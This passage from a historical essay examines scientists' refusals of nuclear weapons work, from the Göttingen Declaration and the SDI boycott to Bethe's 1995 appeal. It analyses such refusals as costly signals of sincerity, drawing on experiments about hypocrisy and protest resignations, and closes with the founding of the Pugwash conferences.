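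Much of the *Göttingen Declaration* (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957) was about what nuclear weapons could do. In the English version on the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto* page, the eighteen signatories explain that each tactical weapon would have a similar effect to the Hiroshima bomb, and that hydrogen bombs could probably wipe out West Germany's whole population. They accepted that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace, but did not trust it to do so for long. They thought a small country like West Germany would be safest if it voluntarily gave up nuclear weapons of every kind. They said that, in any case, none of them would take part in making, testing or using such weapons, and they promised to keep working on peaceful nuclear energy.

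### Adenauer's answer

Adenauer replied the same day that whether to give up nuclear weapons was a matter of foreign and military policy and had nothing to do with science. Strauss accused the eighteen of helping communism. But even conservative newspapers praised them, and Adenauer faced an election in September, so he invited them to talk.

Five of them went to the chancellery on April 17. Heisenberg stayed away, still annoyed about the government's earlier decisions on nuclear research. Adenauer spoke for 45 minutes, and two generals used a world map to explain the military balance. During a break, an official walked each scientist round the garden. After lunch, Adenauer suggested a joint statement, which his press secretary had already drafted.

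In the statement, the government said it would not produce its own nuclear weapons and so had no reason to approach German scientists about developing them. The five scientists got some changes to the draft, but the final version left out their view that West Germany would be safer without nuclear weapons. Lorenz thinks they walked into a trap. The press secretary also said the army would not receive nuclear weapons for the next 18 to 24 months, when the government had no such decision to make.

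Adenauer's party found a physicist to support it, Pascual Jordan, who had helped Born and Heisenberg develop quantum mechanics. Jordan wrote a pamphlet against the declaration, and 100,000 copies were printed. He called the declaration an invitation to collective suicide and argued that physicists were less qualified than the average newspaper reader to judge security policy. The party gave him a good place on its list of candidates, and he sat in parliament for four years without making a speech.

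### What the declaration changed

The eighteen changed the political debate. The opposition Social Democrats had already asked for a parliamentary debate on nuclear weapons, but the scientists brought it far more attention when it took place in May. The Free Democrats also took up the issue in their election programme. Adenauer worried about losing votes, especially after Albert Schweitzer, the missionary doctor and Nobel laureate, broadcast his own warning in April.

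They had much less effect on policy. Adenauer's party and its Bavarian ally won an absolute majority in September. In March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army with the most modern weapons, which opened the way to nuclear ones. By 1963 the army had launchers for American warheads, which neither West Germany nor the United States could fire without the other's consent. This was close to what Adenauer and Strauss had wanted.

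Lorenz concludes that the eighteen signatories influenced the government for a few months at most. He calls it a clear exaggeration to credit the declaration, as admirers often do, with keeping West Germany from becoming a nuclear power. His best evidence is that secret talks with France and Italy about producing bombs together continued after the declaration, and ended only when Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958 and stopped them. The United States also did not want an independent West German bomb.

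Lorenz is persuasive about the bomb, but the eighteen also had a narrower aim. They did not want anyone to ask them or their institutes to build weapons, and they were satisfied when the government said publicly that it would not ask them to. The government was mostly repeating an old promise, though, and because the talks with France and Italy failed, nobody found out what it would have asked of them otherwise.

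Some of the same scientists had signed a similar appeal at Mainau, on Lake Constance, in 1955, and hardly anyone remembers it. One reason may be that it did not include a promise to refuse weapons work. But it also did not target a particular government or come five months before an election, so it is hard to say how much the refusal contributed to the success of the later text.

### Did they give up anything?

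West Germany had no bomb programme, so the eighteen were turning down work that nobody had offered them. Weizsäcker, Walcher and Gerlach admitted this and explained that they had been thinking of what might happen later. Lorenz notes that the eighteen's jobs were also safe, unlike those of the seven Göttingen professors who lost their posts after protesting against their king in 1837.

They also had something to gain, because several were building careers in civil nuclear power, and a clear break with weapons helped protect its reputation. Heisenberg once called the nuclear industry a further development of the chemical industry, a claim similar to Adenauer's remark about artillery. Haxel had argued in 1952 that every uranium power station was inevitably a factory for nuclear explosives, and that no government would refrain from using the plutonium in a crisis. If he was right, scientists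 who refused weapons work but built reactors would not prevent a government from getting the bomb.

The objection is weaker if the government might really have wanted a bomb. Kollert (2000) argues that Adenauer and Strauss wanted Germany to be able to produce nuclear weapons, not only to equip its army with American ones. As late as January 1963, Adenauer told de Gaulle that Germany did not want atomic bombs unless world events forced it to. Many of the eighteen also ran the institutes that a programme would have needed. They gave up little by refusing early, which makes the refusal weaker proof of their sincerity, but it could still have seriously obstructed a programme by leaving the government without staff.

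### Wiener and the pacifists

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), refused publicly but alone. During the war he had worked on automatic anti-aircraft guns. When a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper on controlled missiles, he declined and published his reply in the *Atlantic Monthly* in January 1947. Strand recounts in *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* that Wiener also made national news that month by cancelling a talk at an MIT symposium on calculating machines because the military was funding it.

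Wiener's refusal cannot have delayed the missile work much, because the paper belonged to a government organisation that could supply it if it wished, as he told the researcher (Wiener, 1947). In *Pure Science*, a column in a Trotskyist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use, and added that Wiener knew this.

The Society for Social Responsibility in Science, founded in 1949, tried to turn this kind of individual decision into a movement. Kelly Moore's *Disrupting Science* describes its founders as pacifists who wanted to persuade other scientists to give up all research that might contribute to war. This was a much broader commitment than refusing to build one weapon, and it was probably harder to win support for. Bethe could not honestly have made this commitment, because his refusal had an exception for war.

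Some scientists made similar promises informally. Mather (1950), speaking less than three weeks after Truman announced the hydrogen bomb, said that some Americans had vowed to avoid any research whose basic purpose was destruction. He also mentioned trouble recruiting people to work on the bomb, but did not say that the vows caused it. He saw little point in such vows while Soviet scientists kept working.

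### The boycott of "Star Wars"

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles. The proposal became a large research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". In spring 1985 the programme's science office began recruiting on campuses. It received about 3,000 inquiries and advertised the response as overwhelming. Academics at Cornell and the University of Illinois answered with a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money.

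The signatories wanted to do more than withhold their labour. In the text reproduced by the American Physical Society, they argued that taking the money would lend their universities' names to a dubious programme and help it in Congress, and they encouraged others to join them. *Interface with the Public*, the society's discussion of the ethics of signing, points out that anyone who only wanted to refuse the money could have done so silently.

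The pledge spread quickly, especially among physicists. The figures for October 1985 come from The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) and a newspaper report, *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*. Those for May 1986 come from Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Those for October 1986 come from a Christian Science Monitor article quoted alongside UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985).

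| Date | Spread of the pledge | Physics departments |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | More than 40 campuses | Majorities of the faculty at 12 universities; 42 of 56 faculty and senior researchers at Princeton; a third of Harvard's physicists |
| May 1986 | 3,700 faculty and 2,800 graduate students | Majorities in 59 departments |
| October 1986 | Nearly 7,000 faculty and graduate students | Nearly 60 percent of the combined faculties of 20 leading departments |

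Many scientists signed, but they were not a representative sample. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, therefore paid for a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists. They called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 percent. But 77 percent favoured basic laboratory research on it, according to Physics Today. So most physicists shared the signatories' doubts about the system, but probably not their objection to all of the research.

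Signing was also easier for professors than for scientists at industrial and government laboratories, who rarely controlled where their funding came from. For some of these laboratory scientists, the pledge would have amounted to a promise to resign. Instead, they circulated a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. Professors could usually look for other grants, although they took some risk, because a senior Pentagon official, Donald Hicks, had told the Senate that he did not want research money to go to outspoken opponents of the department's aims.

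Nobody seems to have measured whether the pledge reduced SDI's funding or made recruitment harder, but the available evidence suggests that any effect was small. Physics Today reported that the share of physics research funded by SDI or the wider Pentagon was growing even as more physicists signed. Simon Worden, an SDI official, said that very little of the programme's work was basic research and that only a small percentage of engineers and technical people had signed. He had an interest in saying so, but a programme run largely through contractors and weapons laboratories could plausibly manage without Princeton's physicists.

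The effect on public opinion is no clearer. In January 1985, before the pledge began, 62 percent of Americans thought such a system could work and 23 percent did not. By November the figures were 58 and 27 percent. The change was small, and the pledge was only one of many criticisms people could have heard that year. Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021) reasonably credit scientists with leading the resistance to SDI, but the pledge was only part of that resistance.

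Some critics of SDI disliked the boycott too. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, was deeply concerned about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about putting pressure on colleagues. Such pressure is a drawback of joint refusal. In a department where three quarters of the physicists have signed, a young researcher who wants SDI funding may find it awkward to say so. Supporters of SDI formed their own group, but it had only about 90 names, including John Wheeler, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb.

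### Bethe's appeal in 1995

Bethe returned to the idea of refusal in July 1995, at the age of 88, shortly before the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima. He called on scientists in all countries to "cease and desist" from developing, improving or making further nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. In *Letter from Nobel Laureate*, he argued that individual scientists could influence the process "by withholding their skills", whether or not governments agreed to stop. With the Cold War over, he could ask for restraint without expecting, as he had in 1951, that a rival would get ahead.

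The Federation of American Scientists, founded by Manhattan Project veterans, released the letter at a Pugwash conference in Hiroshima. Seaborg, who had signed the Franck Report, endorsed it, as did Weisskopf and Robert Wilson. The Pugwash Council also endorsed it, although Pugwash had never issued such an appeal itself. The Federation's *Atomic Scientists Appeal to Colleagues* (1995) reports one explanation for this, that scientists find it much easier to make demands of governments than of colleagues, because asking colleagues to stop implies criticism of those who carry on.

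As at Göttingen, people could sign the same refusal for different reasons. The supporters disagreed about the making and use of the first atomic bombs. At the same conference, Rotblat apologised to the Japanese people for the bombings and called the making of the bomb unnecessary. The federation's president, Jeremy Stone, objected, and Bethe himself believed that the bombings had saved Japanese lives.

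The 1995 appeal does not seem to have stopped work on new nuclear weapons, since Bethe asked President Clinton in 1997 to stop funding such work. In a letter published by the Acronym Institute, he called for an end to physical experiments aimed at designing new types of nuclear weapons. He also asked Clinton not to fund computer experiments, "or even creative thought", meant to produce new categories of them. He wanted the President, the laboratory directors and the scientists to adopt the appeal.

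## How refusing work can make a warning more credible

Most of the scientists who refused weapons work did not slow a programme by much. They may have had more effect on the people who heard about their refusal, because a scientist who gives up a job over a weapon seems to mean what he says about it. Listeners can reasonably treat a refusal as evidence of sincerity if they know about it and the scientist lost something by refusing, but it is much weaker evidence that the warning is correct. In experiments, people trust advocates more when those advocates follow their own advice, but this has much less effect on people's opinions about policy. Officials who resign in protest have rarely changed the policy they resigned over.

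### From a sacrifice to a warning

Anyone can call a weapon dangerous, including people who want attention or dislike the government, but fewer would give up a job over it. Economists call an act a costly signal if it shows sincerity because an insincere person would be less willing to make the sacrifice it requires. In the standard example, which Michael Spence gave in 1973, employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree, which is informative as long as less able people find it harder to get one.

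A scientist's departure can work the same way. A listener learns that he left, judges that he gave something up by leaving, concludes that he is sincere, and gives his warning more weight. The listener can be mistaken at any of these steps.

Listeners may never hear of the sacrifice. Rotblat kept his reason for leaving to himself for decades, so it probably did not impress the journalists who met him in 1955. This problem is common in weapons work because secrecy often limits how fully scientists can explain their decision, especially those with the most to give up.

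Refusing or leaving may also have required little sacrifice. Nobody had offered the Göttingen eighteen the weapons work they refused, and Rotblat went back to a laboratory where he was badly wanted. Even a large sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if sincere people are more willing to make it. A scientist with a better-paid university offer would leave just as readily even if he or she had no objection to weapons.

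Rotblat may instead have left for some other reason. People leave jobs because they are homesick, bored or about to lose them anyway, and a principled explanation sounds better. If Brown is right that Chadwick and the Americans wanted Rotblat gone, his departure is weaker evidence that his conscience troubled him, even if it did.

### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. For a scientist who has left a project, it is:

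P(sincere | left) = P(sincere) × P(left | sincere) ÷ P(left)

P(left | sincere) is the probability that a sincere scientist leaves. The numbers below are assumptions, and nobody has measured them for weapons scientists.

Suppose 1,000 scientists on a project all warn that it is dangerous, and a listener thinks each has a 50 percent chance of being sincere. If 20 percent of the sincere scientists would leave but only 2 percent of the insincere ones would, the listener should expect 100 sincere scientists and 10 insincere ones to leave. Since 100 of those 110 are sincere, learning that someone has left should raise the listener's confidence that the scientist is sincere from 50 to about 91 percent.

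If scientists give up little by leaving, 15 percent of the insincere ones might leave too, perhaps for the publicity. Then 100 of the 175 who leave are sincere, and the listener should be only about 57 percent confident that a scientist who left is sincere.

| Assumption | Sincere who leave | Insincere who leave | Chance that a leaver is sincere | Chance that a stayer is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
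| Leaving is costly | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |
| Leaving is cheap | 20% | 15% | 57% | 48% |
| Most sincere people leave | 80% | 8% | 91% | 18% |

In the first two rows, staying is weak evidence of insincerity because most sincere people also stay. Almost everyone at Los Alamos stayed after Germany's defeat, including Robert Wilson, who had real qualms, so it would be unfair to conclude that he did not care. But if four out of five people who believed a warning would act on it, as in the last row, a listener could reasonably doubt the sincerity of someone who gave the warning and kept working.

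A sacrifice helps most when the speaker is a stranger or the audience distrusts him. With the figures in the first row, a listener who began at 10 percent should rise to 53 percent, but one who began at 90 percent can only rise to 99. Franck had already given up his chair in protest against the Nazis, so he probably had little credibility to gain from another sacrifice in 1945.

### Sincere people can be wrong

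The calculation so far concerns only whether the scientist believes his own warning. His belief is evidence that the danger is real only to the extent that he can judge that danger well.

Suppose the listener initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the danger is real. A sincere, well-informed scientist would warn 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. A sincere but badly informed scientist would warn 80 percent of the time if it were real and 70 percent of the time if it were not, because he worries about almost everything. An insincere speaker would warn half the time either way. Assume that whether someone leaves the work depends only on whether they are sincere. The table shows how likely the listener thinks the danger is after hearing the warning.

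| Chance that the speaker is sincere | If the sincere speaker is well informed | If the sincere speaker is badly informed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (before he leaves) | 44% | 32% |
| 91% (after he leaves at a cost) | 59% | 33% |

The same sacrifice raises the credibility of the well-informed scientist's warning by 15 percentage points, but raises that of the badly informed scientist's warning by only one. Moral authority cannot replace technical authority here, because knowing that a badly informed person is honest gives the listener almost no more reason to believe the warning.

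Scientists were sometimes sincere but mistaken about the bomb. They feared a German bomb that did not exist, and Franck's committee believed what it said when it dismissed deterrence. There were also sincere people on both sides of the hydrogen bomb debate. Teller pressed for the weapon for ten years, which strained some of his friendships, and few people doubted that he believed in it. A listener who trusted whoever had sacrificed most would have had trouble choosing between him and Bethe.

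One scientist's departure is also weaker evidence of danger when the project is large. If every scientist has a 1 percent chance of leaving on principle even when the project is harmless, a laboratory of 20 people has an 18 percent chance of losing somebody, while a laboratory of 1,000 is almost certain to. Outsiders therefore learn very little about a large laboratory from one departure, though they learn something about the scientist who left. They would learn more from the share of the staff who left.

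The people who leave are also likely to rate the danger highest, and the highest estimate in a group is usually too high. The average view of their colleagues might be a better guide, but only if the colleagues can speak freely and have thought about the question. Many at Los Alamos had not thought about it much, and some who had were worried about their careers.

### The right to criticise

A scientist who builds bombs and criticizes others for building them invites the reply "Who are you to talk?" People can object to his moral standing in this way even if they believe he is sincere.

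The best-known discussion of this reply is *Casting the First Stone*, by the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen (2006). Cohen started from a radio interview in which the Israeli ambassador to Britain said that nothing could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. He asked whether the ambassador was in a position to condemn terrorism, without defending terrorism himself, and described two ways in which a critic can lose that position. The critic may have done something as bad, or he may share responsibility for the act he is condemning.

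Rotblat was open to the second charge, though Meitner was open to neither. He had proposed work on the bomb to Chadwick in 1939, so he had helped to start what he later campaigned against, and leaving the project did not change that.

In a 2010 article, *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons*, the American philosopher R. Jay Wallace argued that people who blame others commit themselves to examining their own conduct by the same standard. On his account, hypocritical blame is wrong because the hypocrite skips this examination and protects himself from reproach while exposing others to it, as if his interests counted for more than theirs.

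On Wallace's account, a former participant can keep his standing to criticise others, despite his past work, if he judges himself as severely as he judges them. Rotblat did this when he apologised in Hiroshima in 1995. Bethe's position was more awkward, because he appealed that year for others to stop work that he had done himself for years. He could answer that the reasons for the work had ended with the Cold War, which is a fair defence if the same standard would have excused others in 1951.

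A participant's criticism can still be true. If the designer of a bomb warns that its fallout will kill people a hundred miles away, those people should want to know whether he is right, and he is better placed to know than someone who never worked on the project. The other designers have reason to resent a lecture from him because of his record, but that record is no evidence that the fallout is harmless. A critic's past work can undermine his standing to blame others, but it has little bearing on whether his predictions are right. The Franck Report consists mostly of predictions, which may be one reason its later admirers did not mind that its signatories had helped to build the bomb.

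Arguments about standing are also hard to end. A later reply to Cohen, *Casting the first stone: did Cohen have standing to condemn Israel’s condemnation of terrorism?*, makes the same charge against Cohen, arguing that anger motivated his condemnation of Israel and that he had no standing to voice it.

### Climate researchers and their carbon footprints

There seem to be no experiments on scientists who leave weapons projects. The nearest evidence comes from climate research, where critics often point out that scientists fly to conferences about global warming.

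Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber tested whether climate researchers lose credibility when they don't follow their own advice. According to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016), they ran two online surveys of about 3,000 Americans in total. Participants read about a fictional climate researcher who advised an audience to save energy. The researcher's own energy use varied at random between versions. Participants then rated the researcher's credibility from −1 to +1. The researcher scored 0.55 with low energy use at home and 0.00 with high use.

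The same team repeated the test with 3,646 people and added a question about policy (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019, *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*). They found a similar gap in credibility, 0.51 against 0.07. Support for the policy the researcher recommended, such as a carbon tax, was about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale when he used little energy. For renewable energy, which most participants liked anyway, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

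The gap in credibility was 22 percent of its scale, while the gap in policy support was only about 5 percent of its scale. Much of the frugal researcher's advantage in credibility therefore did not carry over to support for government policy.

Even the figure for credibility is probably somewhat inflated. One of the six questions used to measure it was whether the researcher's behaviour matched his advice, so people who had read that he wasted energy would rate him lower even if they did not doubt his science. Every participant in the 2019 survey also learned that he used either a lot of energy or a little, so the results cannot separate the credit for a sacrifice from the penalty for hypocrisy. A weapons scientist who says nothing about his past might receive neither the credit nor the penalty.

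Attari and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 1,772 people, that is closer to the case of someone who leaves a project. In some versions, the researcher used to fly all over the world or waste energy at home but had since cut down. His credibility recovered to about the level of a researcher with a low carbon footprint. A researcher who still flew to two talks a year was about as credible as one who had given up flying. If people judge weapons scientists in the same way, those who once built bombs would lose little credibility for it after they stopped.

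Greater sacrifice does not always make an advocate more influential. Sparkman (2020) found that advocates with very sustainable lifestyles were no more influential than those with fairly sustainable ones, and perhaps slightly less so. Audiences may see the most committed advocates as extreme. The pacifists of 1949, who wanted scientists to give up any work that could contribute to war, might have had this problem.

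All these surveys measured people's reactions to a short story minutes after they read it. Attari and colleagues also cite work by Kraft-Todd and colleagues on real campaigns to sell solar panels, in which advocates who had installed panels themselves convinced more people to buy them. That is better evidence about behaviour, but owners can also answer practical questions about the panels, so their knowledge may explain some of the effect.

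### Why people dislike hypocrites

Jillian Jordan and colleagues at Yale argued in 2017 that people dislike hypocrites because hypocrites send a false signal. In their account, someone who condemns a wrong seems to imply that he does not commit it, and people feel misled when they learn that he does.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* summarises five online studies of how people judge those who condemn wrongdoing. In the first, 619 participants read stories about offences such as doping or cheating in an exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the offence, but only if they did not know how that character behaved. In the second, condemning an offence improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do it."

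The third study, with 451 participants, compared ratings of three people who had done the same thing, such as downloading music illegally. The average rating was about 45 out of 100 for someone who had said nothing beforehand, 36 for someone who had lied about it and 32 for a hypocrite who had condemned it. In a later replication with 338 people, liars and hypocrites again received lower ratings, with no clear difference between the two.

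The fourth study is the most relevant to scientists who stayed on weapons projects. Jordan and colleagues described "honest hypocrites", who condemned an offence but admitted that they sometimes committed it. Participants rated them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. So a physicist who criticises bomb-building and admits his own part in it, roughly in line with Wallace's theory, may be judged no more harshly than if he had kept quiet. But admitting it does not earn him the credit that a refuser would get, and people may judge illegal downloading very differently from building bombs.

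These results also suggest that audiences sometimes give scientists credit for staying out of weapons work without checking whether they did. If a scientist denounces a weapon and says nothing about his own work, listeners may assume that he never worked on it.

### Converts

Scientists who leave a project often describe a change of mind as well as a sacrifice. In *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019) tried to find out which part of such a story persuades people. They used videos of Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops but later supported them.

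In the experiment, 727 American adults each watched one of three videos, assigned at random. In the first, Lynas only argued for the crops. In the second, he listed the myths he used to believe and corrected them. In the third, which was more than twice as long, he also explained how he had changed his mind. If conversion works as a costly signal, viewers of the second and third videos should have trusted Lynas more than viewers of the first did.

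The second and third videos did not measurably increase the speaker's credibility. On a seven-point scale, it was 0.02 points higher after the second video than after the first, and 0.13 points higher after the third, but neither difference was statistically significant. Viewers did rate his arguments as stronger, by about 0.28 points in both cases. Lyons and colleagues estimated that this improved attitudes to the crops by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect.

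This is evidence against the costly-signal explanation, but it isn't very strong. More than half the viewers of the first video also thought that Lynas had changed his mind, which weakened the comparison. The videos told people little about what he had lost by changing his mind. Lyons and colleagues also asked about attitudes before asking about the arguments, and people who already liked the crops may have rated the arguments more generously for that reason.

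Donald Dutton's 1973 experiment is closer to the case of a scientist who resigns. Lyons and colleagues describe his speakers as mavericks who had left a comfortable position for a new one, apparently out of principle. Audiences trusted these speakers more, and changed their opinions more after hearing them, than audiences whose speakers expressed their organisation's usual view. Dutton made the sacrifice obvious, which may be why he found an effect on trust and Lyons and colleagues did not.

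Converts may even be more persuasive than people who never took part. *The convert as a credible communicator* (Levine and Valle, 1975) compared messages about alcohol from reformed drinkers with one from a lifelong teetotaller. People found the reformed drinkers more persuasive, especially those who used to drink heavily. If the same is true of weapons, it would help explain why Rotblat's decision to leave the bomb project is better known than Meitner's refusal to join it. However, a former drinker also knows more about drinking, so the audience may have been responding to his experience rather than his reform.

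A more recent experiment fits better with Lyons and colleagues. In *Re-Routing Persuasion*, Conlin, Kumble and colleagues showed unvaccinated Americans messages about COVID-19 vaccines. Messages from converts improved their attitudes more than one-sided messages did, but did not directly reduce their resistance to getting the vaccine. In the University of Kansas' *Study shows narrative conversion messages boost attitudes about COVID vaccinations*, the team attributes the improvement to readers recognising someone like themselves and then looking harder at the arguments. Physicists who build bombs might respond similarly to a physicist who used to build them.

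### How colleagues react

But colleagues may resent him. In *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008) asked participants to make a speech against their own views, then told them about someone who had refused on principle. The participants disliked the refuser, but observers who had not made the speech preferred the refuser to someone who had gone along with it.

*Do-gooder derogation* (2011) describes another of their experiments, in which people were asked to pick a burglar from a line-up where the evidence pointed to the only Black suspect. Observers liked a person who refused and called the task offensive, but people who had already accused the suspect did not. They imagined that the refuser would look down on them, which seemed to explain their dislike.

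A scientist who refuses to work on a weapon may impress the public but annoy the people he most needs to persuade. Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos gave him a farewell party, but they thought he was going home because of his wife. The Federation of American Scientists noticed a similar problem with Bethe's 1995 appeal.

Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) point to research suggesting that a group may welcome a moral objection, rather than resent it, when it reminds them of values they already hold. This is more likely if the objector criticises a decision by management rather than work the whole group has chosen to do.

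Scientists might also lose credibility simply for taking a political position. In *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Alabrese, Capozza and Garg showed 3,700 Americans invented academic profiles, and the respondents found politically neutral scientists the most credible. But taking a position on an issue seems to do less damage than joining a political side. PsyPost describes a George Mason University experiment in which a fictional scientist posted six different statements about climate change on Facebook. Only one, a call for more nuclear power stations, harmed his credibility.

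### Officials who resigned in protest

Government officials have also resigned over policy. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), the political scientist Edward Weisband and the lawyer Thomas Franck (not James Franck of the Chicago report) studied senior American officials who resigned between 1900 and 1970. Fewer than one in ten of the nearly 400 protested publicly, and those who did rarely held comparable office again. British ministers who resigned over policy had much better prospects because they kept their seats in Parliament and could return to office when their party needed them.

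In the United States, then, a public protest was more credible because the protester lost access to decision-makers by making it. An official who wanted to influence later decisions had a good reason to leave without protesting.

Anthony Lake left Henry Kissinger's staff in 1970 over the invasion of Cambodia. The Los Angeles Times (1993) notes that he and others left quietly at first, although the press soon found out. He later held Kissinger's old job, national security adviser, under President Clinton. Officials who resigned in open protest occasionally returned to government too. Elliot Richardson resigned as attorney general in 1973 rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, and was back in the cabinet within three years.

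Richardson's resignation is also one of the few that clearly had an effect. President Nixon still had the prosecutor fired, but the public outcry forced him to accept another. Richardson had unusual advantages. The country was already following the case, he held one of the highest offices in government, and nobody needed special knowledge to understand his objection.

Less senior officials have had less success. In 1992 and 1993, four young diplomats left the State Department over American inaction in Bosnia. The first resignation, by George Kenney, shocked Washington, according to The Intercept (2017). Washington International Diplomatic Academy's *Resign or Remain* (2024) gives the three who followed him some credit for the change in policy that led to the Dayton peace agreement of 1995. But the agreement came two years later, after much other pressure at home and abroad, so their influence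 was probably small.

Three more diplomats resigned over the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Matthew Hoh resigned over Afghanistan in 2009. The academy concluded that neither protest changed anything. The Iraq case is discouraging because the three were sincere, gave up their careers and protested in public, and many people have since thought they were right.

Protest resignations now seem to be more common. Clark (2022), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, counts more than a hundred principled resignations during the first Trump administration. In *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group critical of President Trump, lists 72 from the months after his second term began. These figures are not comparable with Weisband and Franck's, since they include many people in less senior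 posts. If officials can now expect support from the other party and a book contract, they also give up less by resigning than they used to, and outsiders should treat resignation as weaker evidence. But 72 resignations over similar orders are harder to dismiss as one person's eccentricity.

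## What made governments and scientists listen to Pugwash

Rotblat had also given up his post on principle, but very few people knew this when he helped start the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West met privately to discuss nuclear weapons. He became a public figure in the mid-1950s because he could explain the hydrogen bomb. Governments came to value Pugwash mainly because some participants advised them and because it gave the two sides an informal way to talk. These contacts probably helped with the 1963 treaty on nuclear testing and the 1972 treaty on missile defence, but the United States and the Soviet Union had other reasons to sign.

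### The Bikini test and the Manifesto

The American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in March 1954 was much more powerful than its designers had expected. Radioactive dust fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone, and one of them died. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) explains that scientists knew little about fallout at the time and that officials were playing down the risk to health. People who doubted the officials therefore needed experts who did not work for them.

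In April, Rotblat discussed the test with Russell on a live BBC television programme. He then analysed the fallout found on the boat. Fusion leaves much less radioactive debris than fission, so the heavy fallout pointed to the bomb's third stage, in which neutrons from the fusion fuel split more uranium. The American authorities were trying to conceal this. Rotblat told Russell what he had found, and published his analysis in 1955.

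Being outside weapons work gave Rotblat the practical freedom to publish an analysis like this, which a physicist on Britain's own bomb programme could hardly have done. By 1954 he worked at a hospital and studied the effects of radiation. But any physicist outside the programme had the same freedom, including those who had never worked on a bomb.

Russell grew increasingly alarmed, and on December 23, 1954 he gave a radio talk about the danger of a war with hydrogen bombs. So many listeners wrote to support him that he decided to ask eminent scientists to sign a statement. Einstein agreed at once and asked Russell to draft it. In April 1955 Russell was flying from Rome to Paris when the captain announced that Einstein had died. He thought the project would collapse, but at his hotel he found a letter with Einstein's signature.

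Russell wanted Nobel laureates to sign, but he cared more about getting signatures from both the left and the right. He partly succeeded. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist, was a declared Communist, and Leopold Infeld came from Poland, but nobody from the Soviet Union signed. Nine of the eleven signatories had won Nobel prizes. The exceptions were Infeld and Rotblat, whom Kraft and colleagues describe as the most junior of the group.

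The Russell-Einstein Manifesto asked readers to put aside their Cold War loyalties and think of themselves as members of a species that might not survive. It called on governments to settle their disputes peacefully and on scientists to meet and discuss the danger.

Russell booked a small room for the launch on July 9 because he doubted that many journalists would come, but he ended up with the largest hall in the building. Rotblat was on holiday in an Irish village when he learned that Russell wanted him to chair the launch. Afterward, hundreds of letters and cables of support arrived from many countries.

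Much of the Manifesto's moral authority must have come from Einstein, whose last public act was to sign it. In 1939 Einstein had urged Roosevelt to look into uranium bombs, but this does not seem to have made people less willing to listen to him in 1955. Russell did most of the talking at the launch, and by Rotblat's account he won the reporters over with his wit.

### What people knew about Rotblat in 1955

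The earliest known public account of why Rotblat left Los Alamos dates from 1982, so his reason can hardly have influenced the journalists at the launch or most of the scientists who came to Pugwash in its first 25 years. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed both treaties long before 1982.

A few friends may have known Rotblat's story earlier, and it may have made them trust him more. It is less likely to have impressed officials, because anyone who looked him up in the wartime security files would have found an accusation of spying along with his resignation.

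In his 2001 history of Pugwash's early years, Rotblat mentions his work on the Manhattan Project because it was why Russell wanted him as chair. He does not mention that he left the project. In 1955, then, having worked on the bomb was more useful to him than having quit.

### Twenty-two scientists in Nova Scotia

Rotblat had already spent years in an organisation that tried and failed to influence nuclear policy. He had founded the British Atomic Scientists Association in 1946, and it began by proposing international control of atomic energy. The association had access to officials, but some of its vice-presidents were close to the government, and they blocked almost any statement against nuclear weapons once Britain had decided to make its own bomb.

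Rotblat and Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also wanted to talk to Soviet scientists, which had been impossible under Stalin, who died in 1953. By 1955 they had drafted an agenda for a conference, and the Manifesto then gave them a reason to hold it. They planned to meet in New Delhi, but Russell cancelled because of the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising of 1956.

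That left them without a host or money. Sachse recounts in *Patronage Impossible* (2020) that the Greek shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis had offered to pay if the scientists met in Monte Carlo. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, had made a similar offer if they met at his lodge in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia fishing village where he was born. Russell's group had turned Eaton down because of this condition, but now accepted.

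In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including four from the Soviet Union, met in Pugwash. They discussed the hazards of nuclear energy in war and peace, international control, and the responsibilities of scientists. The organisers thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, but the participants agreed on most of the main points and decided to continue. They set up a five-member Continuing Committee that included Rotblat, Russell and Rabinowitch.

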